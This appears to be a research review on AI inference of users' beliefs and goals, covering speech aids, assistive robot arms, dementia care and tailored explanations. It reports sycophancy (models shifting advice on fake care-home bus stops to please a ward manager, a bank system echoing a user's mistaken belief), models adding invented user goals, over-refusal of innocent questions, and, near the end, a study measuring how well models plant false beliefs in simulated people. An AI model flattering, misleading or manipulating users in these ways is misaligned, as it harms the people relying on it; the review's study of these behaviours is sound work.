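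The skill carried over from the software to conversations with people, which many studies of this kind don't test. But the trial was small, and comparing participants with a waiting list can't show whether Noora works better than practising with a friend. The trial also measured what participants said, so it can't show whether they became better at recognising feelings or already recognised them and learned what other people expect to hear. A trial registration copied by FindATrial lists a larger Stanford study, with 540 planned participants.

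The blog Autism Answers Back objects in *Noora* that the chatbot of that name trains only autistic people and equates empathy with a particular set of non-autistic signals. But Dolan points out that Noora is meant for people who have asked for this help. Both points can be right, since someone may reasonably want to learn what colleagues expect even if the colleagues should also learn something.

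NeuroBridge trains non-autistic colleagues by having them chat with an AI character that takes language literally. The user drafts a message, the program offers three versions, and the user tries to pick the clearest. Anyone who chooses "Is there a way to speed this up?" learns that it could be read as a yes-or-no question, and that "What methods can I use?" is clearer. Three autistic advisers helped design the exercises, which also cover figures of speech, emojis and replies that seem blunt.

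Twelve people tried it. They mostly agreed that it had helped them recognise differences in communication, rating it 5.83 out of 7 on average. But the study had no control group or test beforehand, and nobody observed them talking to an autistic person afterwards. Some came away with a stereotype. One thought the character's comprehension was "a bit below average", and others wondered why a simple emoji would confuse anyone. The autistic advisers had said that such emojis can be confusing, depending on the context.

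A workplace can also remove the need for interpretation by stating its expectations. Curry, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Workplace Ambiguity and Technology Support for Autistic and IDD Workers*, interviewed eleven relatives and professionals who support autistic workers and workers with intellectual or developmental disabilities. The interviewees described expectations that nobody stated until a worker broke them. Their ideas for technology included discreet real-time prompts, tools that translate vague feedback, and sensors that detect stress and suggest a way to calm down.

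Curry and colleagues warn that employers could also use such tools to monitor workers. A sensor that alerts an employee to her own tension could also alert her manager, who might take the tension as a sign that she is unsuited to the job. They argue that workers should control the tools, and that employers should state their expectations before penalising anyone for missing them. The manager with the rota could help by writing, "No, I'd like to keep the current one."

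## How do speech aids and assistive robots guess what a user means to say or do?

Speech aids and assistive robots take the little a user can express, such as a few letters or a push on a joystick, and look for the intended sentence or movement that would best explain it. A correct guess saves the user a lot of effort, but if the guess is wrong, someone who typed only initials to avoid typing a sentence has to type more to correct it.

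### From initials to a sentence

People with little or no speech often use augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), which includes picture boards and devices that read typed text aloud. *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) reports that speech can exceed 150 words per minute, while some people manage only about 2 with a text-based aid. People paralysed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) may type by looking at letters on a screen one at a time while a camera tracks their eyes.

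Google researchers built SpeakFaster to reduce the number of letters these users need. Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication*, explain how it works:

1. The user types the first letter of each word, such as "ishpitb".
2. After each letter, a language model uses the letters and the conversation so far to suggest five sentences.
3. If one of them is "I saw him play in the bedroom", the user selects it and the device speaks it.
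4. If the closest is "I saw him play in the backyard", the user selects "backyard" and gets other words beginning with B that fit.
5. If nothing is close, the user spells part of a word ("bedr") and the model tries again. In the worst case, the user spells out everything.

The earlier conversation helps the model because many sentences share the same initials. *Multi-System Cognitive Steering for Generative Communication* (2026) gives the example of "A G U O T", which could be "a good use of time" or "always get up on time". In simulations of SpeakFaster, users needed to type only the initials for about two-thirds of sentences when the model had the earlier conversation, and for about half as many when it didn't. With the conversation, an ideal user would save 66% of keystrokes, compared with 48% for Google's ordinary predictive keyboard.

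Two men with ALS tried it. The table shows their speeds in words per minute.

| User and task | Usual eye-gaze keyboard | SpeakFaster |
|---|---|---|
| First man, set sentences | 4.05 | 6.54 |
| First man, his own sentences | 4.37 | 6.38 (not significant) |
| Second man | 8.1 | 10.4 |

The second man's comparison is rough, because his usual speed was measured over six months of daily life and his SpeakFaster speed over 27 phrases in test conversations. Both men gained because each letter takes an eye-gaze typist so long. The first man needed 3.5 to 5 seconds per letter. But he also needed about 13 seconds to choose among the suggested sentences when copying, and 21 seconds when composing his own. For 19 people without disabilities who typed by hand, the time spent choosing cancelled out the benefit. They were 13% faster with set sentences but 10% slower with their own, according to the published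 version, *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* (2024).

When copying sentences with SpeakFaster, these 19 people got 2.5% to 2.9% of words wrong, which was not significantly different from their error rate with the ordinary keyboard. This shows they could reproduce a sentence the researchers gave them. When people compose their own sentences, there is no original to compare with, and the only record of what they meant is the suggestion they chose.

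The kind of error also matters. *3-Key-Input* (2026) tested typing with only three keys, using a language model to work out the intended letters. The errors were concentrated in content words, including names and technical terms. A sentence with the wrong name can still be fluent, so a listener has no reason to doubt it.

### Whose words are they?

The most detailed record of everyday use comes from one person, Tobias Weinberg, who has used AAC for more than a decade. In *I, Robot?*, Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues (2025) trained a version of GPT-4.1-mini on seven months of his messages. He then used it on his phone for three months, and it suggested how to finish each message.

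Weinberg accepted suggestions in 153 of 6,564 messages (2.3%). In 114 of the 153, he accepted every suggested word, which the researchers interpret as strong alignment with what he intended. But this figure excludes the thousands of messages in which he accepted nothing, and his diary shows that he sometimes accepted things he had not intended to say. For example, while he was describing a study, the model added that the study's author "later analyzed the themes in the responses". He accepted this because it was accurate and helpful, "despite not being something that I initially intended to say".

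The model was good at explaining Weinberg's research and at mixing Spanish and English as he does. But when he was at an airport, late for a flight, he rejected all 130 of its suggestions. It also brought up his religious background in professional introductions. These problems may be partly because the model had access only to the message he was typing and not to the conversation, which had made a large difference in the SpeakFaster simulations. Weinberg shows people his screen as he types, and some attributed suggestions to him before he had accepted them. One friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me."

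Weinberg types on a full keyboard, so he can reject a suggestion by continuing to type. Someone who selects letters with a single switch can't do this as easily. Frisch and colleagues point out that correcting errors can take up much of a user's time, and that tired users may increasingly accept longer predictions. Even people who can type easily accept words they wouldn't have chosen. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with AI suggestions, most participants said they accepted a suggestion mainly because they broadly agreed with it. One participant had not thought of some of the points until the AI suggested them.

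Checking a suggested sentence is hardest for people who have trouble with language itself. *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC* (2025) gave people with aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke, a tool that turns keywords into full sentences to choose from. The participants trusted it strongly, and one man who usually replies with single words called a generated sentence "beautiful". But someone who can't form a sentence may also have trouble noticing when a generated one differs slightly from what they meant.

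Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Communication Aids and the Challenge of Authentic Authorship*, compare the worst case to facilitated communication, a discredited technique in which a helper guides a disabled person's hand over a keyboard. Blinded tests showed that the messages overwhelmingly came from the helper. Griffiths and colleagues had ChatGPT reply to a friend's remarks about rain and a pub crawl with no input from any AAC user. The result looks like a pleasant chat but contains nothing from the person supposedly speaking. They don't claim every aid with a language model works like this, and SpeakFaster doesn't, since the user supplies the initials and chooses the sentence. They are particularly concerned about children, who may lose the chance to work out what they think if a device supplies an adult-sounding sentence.

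A conference abstract from ISAAC, the International Society for Augmentative and Alternative Communication, reports that professionals fear models will change or invent content, while users worry about style, tone and unfair judgements of who wrote a message. *Why So Serious?* (2024) reports a related worry that listeners will think users can't communicate or won't make the effort.

Gavin Clifton, an author who uses AAC, disagrees that typing slowly without AI is more authentic. In Communication Matters' *When the Conversation Doesn’t Wait* (2026), he describes deleting finished sentences because the conversation had moved on, and argues that a joke that arrives three topics late doesn't represent him either. He uses AI prompts for banter but writes songs slowly and without generative AI, and says, "I want to be the one who decides which the moment needs." His argument is a good reason not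 to assume that fewer AI-written words are always better, but it depends on his ability as a professional writer to tell when the words are wrong.

### How a robot arm infers a goal

In shared control, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick or similar device, and the robot adds its own movements. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) describes the standard steps, which use the same Bayesian updating as the example of the user who says "I'm fine".

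1. The robot starts with a list of candidate goals, such as picking up the mug, the bowl or the phone on a table.
2. Each time the person moves the joystick, it updates the probability of each goal g:

   P_new(g) ∝ P(movement | situation, g) × P_old(g)

3. It calculates its confidence, which is the probability of the likeliest goal minus that of the runner-up.
4. It blends the person's command with its own:

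   final command = (1 − β) × person's command + β × robot's command

The robot's share of control, β, depends on its confidence. Suppose the three goals start out equally likely, and the person pushes the joystick in a direction they would choose with probability 0.6 if they wanted the mug, 0.3 if they wanted the bowl and 0.1 if they wanted the phone. The probabilities of the three goals become 60%, 30% and 10%, and the confidence is 0.3. After a second identical push, they are about 78%, 20% and 2%, and the confidence is 0.59. If β equals the confidence, the robot's share rises from 0 to 59% in two pushes.

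Designers use other rules too. The robot in *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* (2020) starts to help once any goal's probability passes 50%, which in this example would be after the first push. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) describes a rule that sets confidence by how close the arm is to an object. The rule is simple, but an arm that passes the mug on its way to something else will look like it is reaching for the mug. In *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026), the robot instead learns to choose its share of control from the probabilities of all the goals and from constraints such as nearby obstacles.

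All of these methods have trouble if the person wants something that isn't on the list. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) stresses that the true goal has to be among the robot's candidates, because the robot considers no others. Suppose the person wants a napkin that the robot has not recognised as a goal. Their push might fit all three candidates badly, with probabilities of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. Bayes' rule uses only the ratios between these numbers, so the result is again 60%, 30% and 10%, and the robot becomes just as confident about the mug as before. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) proposes making the robot's share of control depend on how well the most likely goal explains the person's movements. Here even that goal explains them poorly, so the robot would leave the person in control.

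The person may not know why the arm is drifting towards the mug, because the robot's estimate is usually invisible. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) describes displays that draw a box around the most likely object, or around every candidate object along with its confidence score. Without such a display, the person can only push harder the other way. The opposing commands partly cancel out, so the arm slows down, and someone with little strength or control has to keep pushing.

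### Goals the user never stated

People also leave goals out because they assume the system already knows them. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to use a credit card at the end of the month. The chatbot pays immediately from the current account and triggers overdraft fees.

They generated 500 planning problems of five standard types to test whether language models can detect such goals. In one type, a robot stacks blocks. The person wants block 5 on block 1, block 3 on block 4 and block 2 in the robot's hand, but the robot knows only about the first goal. The person also has false beliefs about the starting position and has made a plan based on them. The model is given the plan, the true situation, the person's version of it and the goal the robot knows, and has to name everything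 the person wants. An action in the plan that the known goal doesn't require is a clue to the other goals.

Sikes and Sreedharan first asked the models directly for the person's goals. In a second experiment, they had the models ask questions before naming the goals, and another language model answered on the person's behalf. A model was marked correct only if it named all of the person's goals and no others.

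| Type of problem | Gemma-4-26B, directly | Gemma, after questions | Qwen3.5-27B, directly | Qwen, after questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Childsnack | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Driverlog | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellite | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Asking questions helped a lot with the blocks but made Qwen worse on the other four types. Gemma found more of the hidden goals in every type after asking, but it also added goals the person didn't have in 33% of its answers, up from 17%. Qwen's rate rose from 11% to 36%. A home robot that misses a goal leaves a job unfinished, but if it acts on an invented goal, it could do something the user then has to undo.

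The low scores are surprising because the model playing the person had the true goals and often listed them. Its answers sometimes included false information, such as that the robot's list of goals was complete, so they caused some of the errors. None of the models generated a question unprompted in the first experiment, but their instructions were to name the goals, and nobody was there to reply. The experiments used fairly small models and abstract puzzles, so they don't show how often a leading model would fail to identify what a person at home wants.

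### When the user is wrong about the time or place

People with dementia may believe that it is morning in the middle of the night, or that a parent who died long ago is about to visit. *DEMENTIA-PLAN* (2025), a language-model assistant, searches separate records of the user's daily routine and memories to answer questions such as "Don't we have the gardening club this morning?" This can reveal a false belief if the records are accurate. But if the club has changed days and nobody has updated the schedule, the assistant could correct a user who was right. That user may be used to being told they are mistaken, and so may believe the assistant.

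Even when a system correctly infers what a person with dementia believes, carers disagree on how to respond. For *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) interviewed 14 family carers and professionals. One professional carer said trying to reorient residents can overwhelm them. Another said, "sometimes we tell the truth, sometimes we don't, to reduce stress." A family carer had found that telling a relative the time worked early in the illness but no longer did. Yet one carer thought a correction might be easier to hear from a computer, because people get tired of carers correcting them.

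Twelve of the 14 participants were open to help from a robot, and ten wanted it to alert a carer in some situations, such as when safety was at risk. Someone who heads for the front door at 3 a.m. needs a different response from someone who is mistaken about the day of the week. Akinrintoyo and Salomons conclude that robots should sometimes offer reassurance or distraction, or do nothing. They did not test a robot or interview anyone with dementia.

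Carers have several alternatives to correcting a person with dementia. One is validation, which *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* (2026) describes as acknowledging the person's feelings, particularly when what they say doesn't match reality. If a woman asks where her late mother is, a carer might say, "You must miss her." Another is the therapeutic lie, such as answering that the parent will "come tomorrow", an example given in *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (2023). This may calm her but leaves her waiting for someone who won't come. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (2025), a review of research on deception, notes that judgements about when such lies are acceptable mostly reflect the views of carers and researchers, with little direct input from people with dementia.

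The advice language models give carers depends on how the carer asks. Kolb (2026), in *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear*, asked four models about fake bus stops, which some care homes install so that residents who want to leave will sit and wait. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the four, scored all the answers on seven points, such as whether they mentioned the deception and called for a separate decision about each resident. When the question was neutral, GPT-5 averaged 7.0 and Mistral Large 6.0. When an experienced ward manager said the team was in favour and asked for help setting up a bus stop, GPT-5 fell to 4.0 and Mistral Large to 0.2. Some of the drop must come from the change of task, since a request for practical help invites less discussion of ethics than a request for an assessment. But the residents, who were not the ones asking, had the same interests in both cases.

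### What an accepted guess shows

In all these cases, the person who suffers from a wrong guess also has trouble correcting it. An eye-gaze typist has to spend many seconds on each letter of a correction, someone using a robot arm has to push against it, and someone with dementia may not know there is anything to correct. Developers can therefore easily mistake a lack of objections for success.

Suppose, for illustration, that a speech aid's suggestions are right 70% of the time and that users accept 95% of the right ones. If correcting an error is easy and users accept only 10% of the wrong ones, about 96% of the accepted suggestions are right. If correcting is exhausting and they accept 60% of the wrong ones, the figure falls to about 79%, not much higher than the 70% for all suggestions. An aid that learns from accepted sentences would then learn many that its user never meant.

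Frisch and colleagues suggest asking users to review their own logs later and rate how accurate the AI-assisted messages were. They also suggest tasks in which a message has to convey a specific idea. If only the user knew the idea beforehand, the model could not pass with a fluent guess. Blinded tests exposed facilitated communication in a similar way. Neither method would work well for many people with dementia, who may not remember the conversation. Researchers would have to judge the reply by how the person behaved at the time, but a person who seems calm may have been misled.

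## Do explanations improve when a system models what its user understands?

Explanations should improve when a system models what its user understands, because a good explanation supplies what the user is missing. But the evidence from language models is weak so far. Models often fail to write for the audience specified in the prompt, and their explanations can make people much more confident without making them much better at the task.

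### Explaining something to someone in particular

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) reviewed research from philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to each other. An event usually has many causes, and people choose one or two to mention based on what they think the listener already knows.

In an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues, participants read a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight. They then explained the assault to another person, who they were told already knew about George, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. Participants adapted their explanations to what the listener supposedly knew, and tended to choose an unusual fact that they thought the listener didn't know. The experiment didn't test whether listeners understood these tailored explanations better.

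Telling users everything is a poor alternative to modelling what they understand. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Adding irrelevant details about the student made the predictions less extreme in both cases, apparently because people assumed the details mattered. A system that includes facts the user already knows could therefore weaken the effect of the one fact the user needs.

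Shvo and colleagues turn this idea into a definition. A statement α explains a fact β to person i if the following is true:

[α]ᵢ (Bᵢβ ∧ ¬Bᵢ⊥)

Here [α]ᵢ means "after i revises their beliefs to include α", Bᵢβ means that i believes β, and ¬Bᵢ⊥ means that i does not believe a contradiction. When Mary explains the wet floor to her housemates, "it rained" is enough for Bob, who knows the roof has a hole, but not for Tom, who doesn't.

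Many logical definitions of explanation only add information to what the listener believes, so they can't handle a listener whose false belief conflicts with the explanation. For example, someone who thinks last night was dry has to give up that belief before an explanation that involves overnight rain can work. Users who are puzzled by a machine's decision often hold a false belief that conflicts with the explanation in the same way.

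### Finding the smallest correction

Model reconciliation applies this idea to software that plans actions. Chakraborti and colleagues introduced it in 2017, and Miller describes it as aligning the system's model with the user's, for example with as few changes as possible. Let S be the system's model of the situation, U its estimate of the user's model, and d a decision that puzzles the user. The explanation is the smallest set of corrections E that meets two conditions:

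- every correction in E replaces something in U with what S contains
- d makes sense in the corrected model, U + E

In much of this research, a decision makes sense if it is the best available plan. In other cases, the user only needs to see why the system can or can't do something. Either way, the system can ignore most differences between its own model and the user's, and correct only those that make the decision puzzling.

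Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, used this approach for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that helps people with severe motor impairments. In their main example, a user asks why the robot can't grasp the "greenish cup" in front of them. The relevant parts of the two models look like this:

| | User's model | Robot's model |
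|---|---|---|
| Green mugs are in the robot's database | Yes | Yes |
| The robot has located a green mug here | Yes | No |
| The robot can grasp mugs | Yes | Yes |

The user's model does not account for the failure. Changing the second row is enough to account for it, so the robot tells the user that it has not located the mug. If they also disagreed about whether a drawer was open, the robot would leave that out, because the drawer has nothing to do with the mug.

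Earlier methods often assumed that the system already had the user's whole model. Besch and colleagues consider this unrealistic, since nobody wants to list all their beliefs for a robot. They get the part they need from the question itself. Anyone who asks why the robot can't grasp the greenish cup presumably thinks that there is one and that the robot should be able to pick it up. A language model matches the user's words to the names in the robot's records, then looks for the mismatch. There are five possible results:

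| What the search finds | Example |
|---|---|
| The object is not in the database | The user wants the robot to grasp a pineapple |
| The robot has not located the object | The user asks about a purple mug |
| Something else has to happen first | The robot must be holding a container before it can pour |
| Nobody has trained the robot to do this | The user wants an apple cut |
| Nothing is in the way | The robot can grasp the apple after all |

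In the case of the greenish cup, the user is right that the mug is there, and the robot has failed to detect it. Explaining this wouldn't get the user a drink, so the user can also correct the robot. A model that can interpret images checks the view from the robot's camera and may suggest moving the wheelchair to see the mug better. If that doesn't work, the user steers the arm to the mug and the robot adds it to its records. When the user objects that a drawer is closed, the robot simply overwrites its own record. This corrects the robot's mistakes, but it also means the robot adopts the user's false beliefs. The user also can't fix gaps in the robot's general knowledge, such as the missing pineapple.

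Besch and colleagues tested the method on 40 episodes with a simulation of the robot, running each three times. It explained 100% of the cases about whether the robot had located an object correctly, and 78.79% of the cases in which another step had to happen first. Its suggestions for recovering from an error were right 78.12% of the time. Several mistakes came from odd names in the robot's records. The kitchen cabinet was listed as "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes took for an IKEA bag. Adding a short dictionary of such terms raised the 78.79% to 92.42%, but the researchers wrote it after seeing the mistakes and tested it on the same 11 episodes.

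The same language model did considerably worse when it had only the camera image and not the robot's records, so a plausible explanation of what might have gone wrong can't replace those records. The study doesn't show whether the explanations help disabled users, because the experimenters asked the questions themselves.

### Can a language model write for a particular reader?

The robot only had to find one mistaken belief, and the user's question pointed to it. Explaining a whole topic is harder, because the system needs a broader picture of what the user knows. Researchers usually simplify the problem by telling the model who the reader is.

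Joshi, He and colleagues (2025), in *ELI-WHY*, had GPT-4 answer 400 questions, such as why leaves change colour in the autumn. It answered each one three times, for adults educated to elementary school, high school or graduate level. Three readers per explanation then judged which level it suited. Their majority view matched the intended level about 50% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. For 40 of the questions, the researchers also searched the web for explanations at each level, and readers matched 79% of these to the intended level.

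Readers thought most of GPT-4's explanations suited high school students. The explanations for graduates were longer and used rarer words, but most explanations for all three audiences scored between high school and college level on readability formulas. When a question resembled those on the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", GPT-4 was more likely to answer simply, even if the prompt asked for a graduate-level explanation. The topic seems to have affected the level of the explanations more than the description of the reader did.

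In a second study, adults at each level of education read explanations and reported whether they had learned anything. An explanation counted as informative only if it introduced a new concept and connected it to something the reader already knew. GPT-4's explanations were about 20% less informative on this measure than web explanations. The gap was largest for specialists. Readers with graduate training in physics found an explanation that was both informative and written for their level for only 19% of the questions.

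This version of GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models may follow such instructions better. But even a model that followed them perfectly would have had little information about what its reader knew, since a physicist may know nothing about leaves. In the second study, the researchers avoided this problem by asking readers what was new to them, which GPT-4 had no chance to do.

*Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model explained plans that divide work between robots and people, on either a building site or a farm. Each explanation was meant for AI experts, finance and administrative staff, or people with no special knowledge. Five computer scientists read all 72 explanations and correctly identified the audience 49.8% of the time for the building site and 62.4% for the farm. They had the most trouble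 with explanations for non-experts, perhaps because the plans were full of terms such as "Pareto optimality". None of the five worked in finance, so they may have been poor judges of what finance staff need.

Vázquez and colleagues designed their system, COMPASS, to estimate a user's attention and understanding and adjust the length, tone and format of its explanations. In a demonstration, it switched to short bullet points after predicting that an expert was less attentive at the end of a long day. But they didn't test such predictions on real users. The 32 people in their main study read an explanation, chose the length, tone and format they preferred, and then read a new version. Most rated the new version 3 to 5 out of 5 for helping them understand the plan better.

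That result is weak evidence that tailoring works. Reading about the same plan twice would probably help anyway, and nobody tested what the participants had understood. The ratings are also hard to compare because the questions differed. For the building plan, all four finance and management staff gave the first explanation 5 out of 5 when asked whether its tone was appropriate, and three of them gave the second a lower score when asked whether its tone was better. Someone who liked both equally could reasonably give the second a 3.

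### Feeling that you understand

Satisfaction, understanding and correct reliance are separate measures of how well an explanation works. Satisfaction is whether people like the explanation or feel that it helped. Understanding is whether they can use it, for example to solve a new problem or predict what the system will do. Correct reliance is whether they follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Vázquez and colleagues measured only satisfaction in this sense.

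In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) surveyed 97 studies in which people used explanations of AI systems. Most of the explanations were simpler than a chatbot's, such as highlighting the words or parts of an image that had influenced a decision. They generally made people feel they understood the system better, but had mixed effects on their understanding when researchers tested it. In one of the studies, Chromik and colleagues found that people rated their own understanding lower once they had to apply it.

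The same gap appears with explanations that language models write. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and had them predict its answer to a related one. For instance, volunteers might see GPT-4's answer on whether a cheetah could outrun a car, then predict its answer for a sports car. They made their predictions first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and then with it.

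With the explanation, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700. Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the questions a second time.

The explanations helped most when they stated a rule that GPT-4 also applied to the new question. But sometimes a persuasive detail in an explanation led people to abandon a correct prediction. One volunteer noticed that an explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

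Language models that took the volunteers' place seemed to benefit far more from the explanations. The stronger model's accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points and the weaker one's by about 31. The comparison is rough, partly because the models could decline to guess. Still, a developer who tested explanations only on models would probably overestimate how much the explanations help people.

*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in a teaching experiment. Participants learned to find the one faulty gate in an electrical circuit by connecting extra power at some point and seeing whether a bulb came on. The best test point splits the possible faults in half. With eight possible faults, a four-four split provides 1 bit of information, while a test that singles out one fault provides 0.54 bits on average.

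A computer program learned this strategy, and language models turned it into explanations in plain English. Other language models then rated the explanations highly. When the researchers used the same method for two tasks from earlier studies, the models preferred its explanations to handwritten ones that had successfully taught people those tasks.

The people in the new experiment did not benefit from the explanations. Of the 144 whose results the researchers analysed, 40 learned from examples and feedback alone, 62 also read the model-written explanations, and 42 read short explanations by experts. The three groups did not differ significantly on the circuits or on two related problems, finding a clog in a system of pipes and finding a number in an ordered list.

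Among the 56 people who did well at the start, those who read the experts' explanations did better on the circuits than both other groups. This could be a chance finding, because the researchers examined several subgroups, but it fits their suggestion that the model-written explanations were too long for the task. The experts had stated the main rule briefly, and the judging models had not penalised length. Everyone in a group read the same text, so the experiment didn't test whether tailoring would have helped. The results show that a high rating from a language model is poor evidence that people will learn from an explanation.

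### Relying on the system at the right times

Explanations can also make people follow bad advice. Suppose a system gives 100 pieces of yes-or-no advice, and 20 are wrong.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 68 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 78 |
| With explanations | 76 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 78 |

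In this invented example, the user catches only 2 of the system's 20 errors with explanations, instead of 10 without them. Measuring trust and total correct decisions would miss this, because trust rises and the total stays the same. If the missed errors are the dangerous ones, as they might be in medicine, the explanations have made things worse.

In their survey, Rong and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who had explanations were less able to spot incorrect predictions. In some of the other studies surveyed, explanations helped people notice errors or make more accurate decisions. About half of the studies that tested trust found that explanations increased it, but more trust is only an improvement if the system deserves it. Asking people about their trust isn't enough, because some say they trust a system and then don't follow its suggestions.

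The survey also contains the best evidence that an explanation's effect depends on the user. Paleja and colleagues found that explanations helped novices perform better when working with an AI system but made experts perform worse. Feng and Boyd-Graber found that novices and experts benefited from different kinds of explanation. A system that could tell the two groups apart might therefore help both. However, the researchers had already identified who was a novice and who was an expert, so these studies don't show that a system could infer a user's expertise accurately enough to choose the right explanation.

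The newer studies of language models did not measure correct reliance, which conversation could improve or worsen. A user who can question a chatbot may discover that its reasoning is flawed, but the chatbot can also answer each objection until the user gives up a justified doubt. To find out which happens more often, researchers would have to include wrong advice and compare users who can question the chatbot with users who only see its recommendation.

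### When the system is wrong about what the user believes

A system that misjudges its user may explain what they already know and leave the real misconception in place. Shvo and colleagues describe three mistakes that Mary could make about Bob:

- She forgets that he knows about the hole, and tells him about both the hole and the rain. He hears more than he needs but understands why the floor is wet.
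- She confuses him with Tom, and tells him only about the hole. He already knew about it and still can't explain the water.
- She assumes he knows that the floor is wet, and says nothing.

A system that tells Bob something he already knows wastes a little of his time, but one that omits something he doesn't know leaves him with a false belief. A system that is unsure whether the user knows a fact should therefore usually include it, as long as it doesn't add so many others that the user misses it.

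The consequences can be more serious when the user has to act on the explanation. Suppose a bank's system refuses Ana a loan because her credit file shows a missed payment. The entry is a mistake, but she doesn't know it exists and assumes that her income was too low. If the system wrongly infers that she knows about the missed payment, it might only explain that the bank doesn't lend to people it considers risky, which she already knew. She may then spend a year trying to earn more instead of having the file corrected.

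A system could also fit its explanation to what the user will accept. If it correctly infers that Ana blames her income, it can tell her that her income was too low. She will probably believe this at once because it matches what she already thinks. The system would then have used an accurate inference to give her a worse explanation. This is a form of sycophancy, and better mental-state inference would make it easier.

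The definition by Shvo and colleagues does not by itself rule out explanations that the explainer doesn't believe. Mary could tell Bob, without believing it, that Tom had poured water all over the floor, and Bob would then believe that the floor was wet. They therefore add the condition that a truthful explanation must be one the explainer believes. Model reconciliation has a similar safeguard because every correction comes from the system's own model. A chatbot that writes freely has no such constraint.

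Even true explanations can mislead if a system chooses them for their appeal. Shvo and colleagues suggest that an explainer might prefer explanations that the listener finds plausible, which could mean those that change the listener's beliefs least. This is sensible when the alternatives are equally good. But Ana's income may have counted slightly against her, and this rule would then favour it over the missed payment. COMPASS learns from whether users accept or reject its explanations, but it adjusts only their length, tone and format. A system that chose the content in the same way would learn to tell people what they already think.

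False details may be especially hard to correct if people regard the software as neutral. Miller describes an experiment by Dodd and Bradshaw in which people read accounts of a car accident. They later remembered false assumptions in the account as facts if it came from a neutral bystander, but not if it came from the driver. Even people who had first observed the correct facts made this mistake.

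Asking Ana whether she was satisfied with the explanation would not reveal either problem. The philosopher Douglas Walton proposes that explainers check understanding with questions that require more than repeating the explanation. The bank's system could ask Ana what would have to change for her to get the loan. If she says she needs to earn more, she still doesn't know about the missed payment.

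## Would more accurate inference make these systems safer?

More accurate inference would prevent many of the harms of misreading people, as long as the system acts on what it infers. It would not help much if the system serves someone whose interests conflict with the user's, and it could make such a system more effective.

Street describes the same tension. Inaccurate inference leads to misunderstood goals and failed communication. Accurate inference helps people get what they need, but it can also make it easier to manipulate them, expose what they would rather keep private, or encourage an unhealthy attachment. Street argued this in 2024, mostly by analogy with human psychology, and called for experiments, several of which now exist.

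### The case for accuracy

Street gives the example of a user who asks for help with filing a tax return. They may want to find an adviser, fill in the form or learn how filing works. A wrong guess wastes a few minutes. But if an assistant with access to email mistakes someone's frustration with their boss for a wish to resign, that person could lose their job. Misreadings become more harmful as assistants do more on their own.

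More accurate inference could help most in detecting crises, because it can reduce both missed crises and false alarms. In the earlier example of a service with 1,000,000 users, 1,500 of them planning suicide, the detector missed 75 people in danger and raised 9,985 false alarms. A detector with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 99.9% would miss 30 people and raise about 1,000 false alarms, and 60% of its flags would be right instead of 12.5%. With fewer flags to handle, the company could do more about each one.

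Many insulting refusals are also misreadings. Street mentions the question of which knot is hardest to untie, which a sailor could ask, or someone planning to tie up a victim. A model that could tell them apart would have less reason to treat the sailor as a suspect.

These benefits depend on how the model replies. *DistressBench* showed that models often recognise a crisis fully but still leave out help that clinicians would want them to offer. Better recognition alone wouldn't fix these omissions.

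### Can a model plant a false belief?

In an ordinary false-belief test, someone moves Jill's toy without her seeing, and the model predicts where she will look for it. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, instead gave the model the task of making Jill believe something false. The model could move objects, change their settings, and send people in and out of rooms, but it could not use verbal persuasion.

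For example, the goal might be for Olivia to believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is in the lobby. The model could bring her into the kitchen while the machine is there, send her away and then move it to the lobby. Harder tasks combined up to three goals or involved one person's belief about what another believes. Of the 600 tasks, 440 required at least one false belief. For each task, the models also read a finished story that achieved the same goal and answered questions about it. They passed only if every answer was right.

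| Model | Passed the questions about beliefs | Produced the required beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
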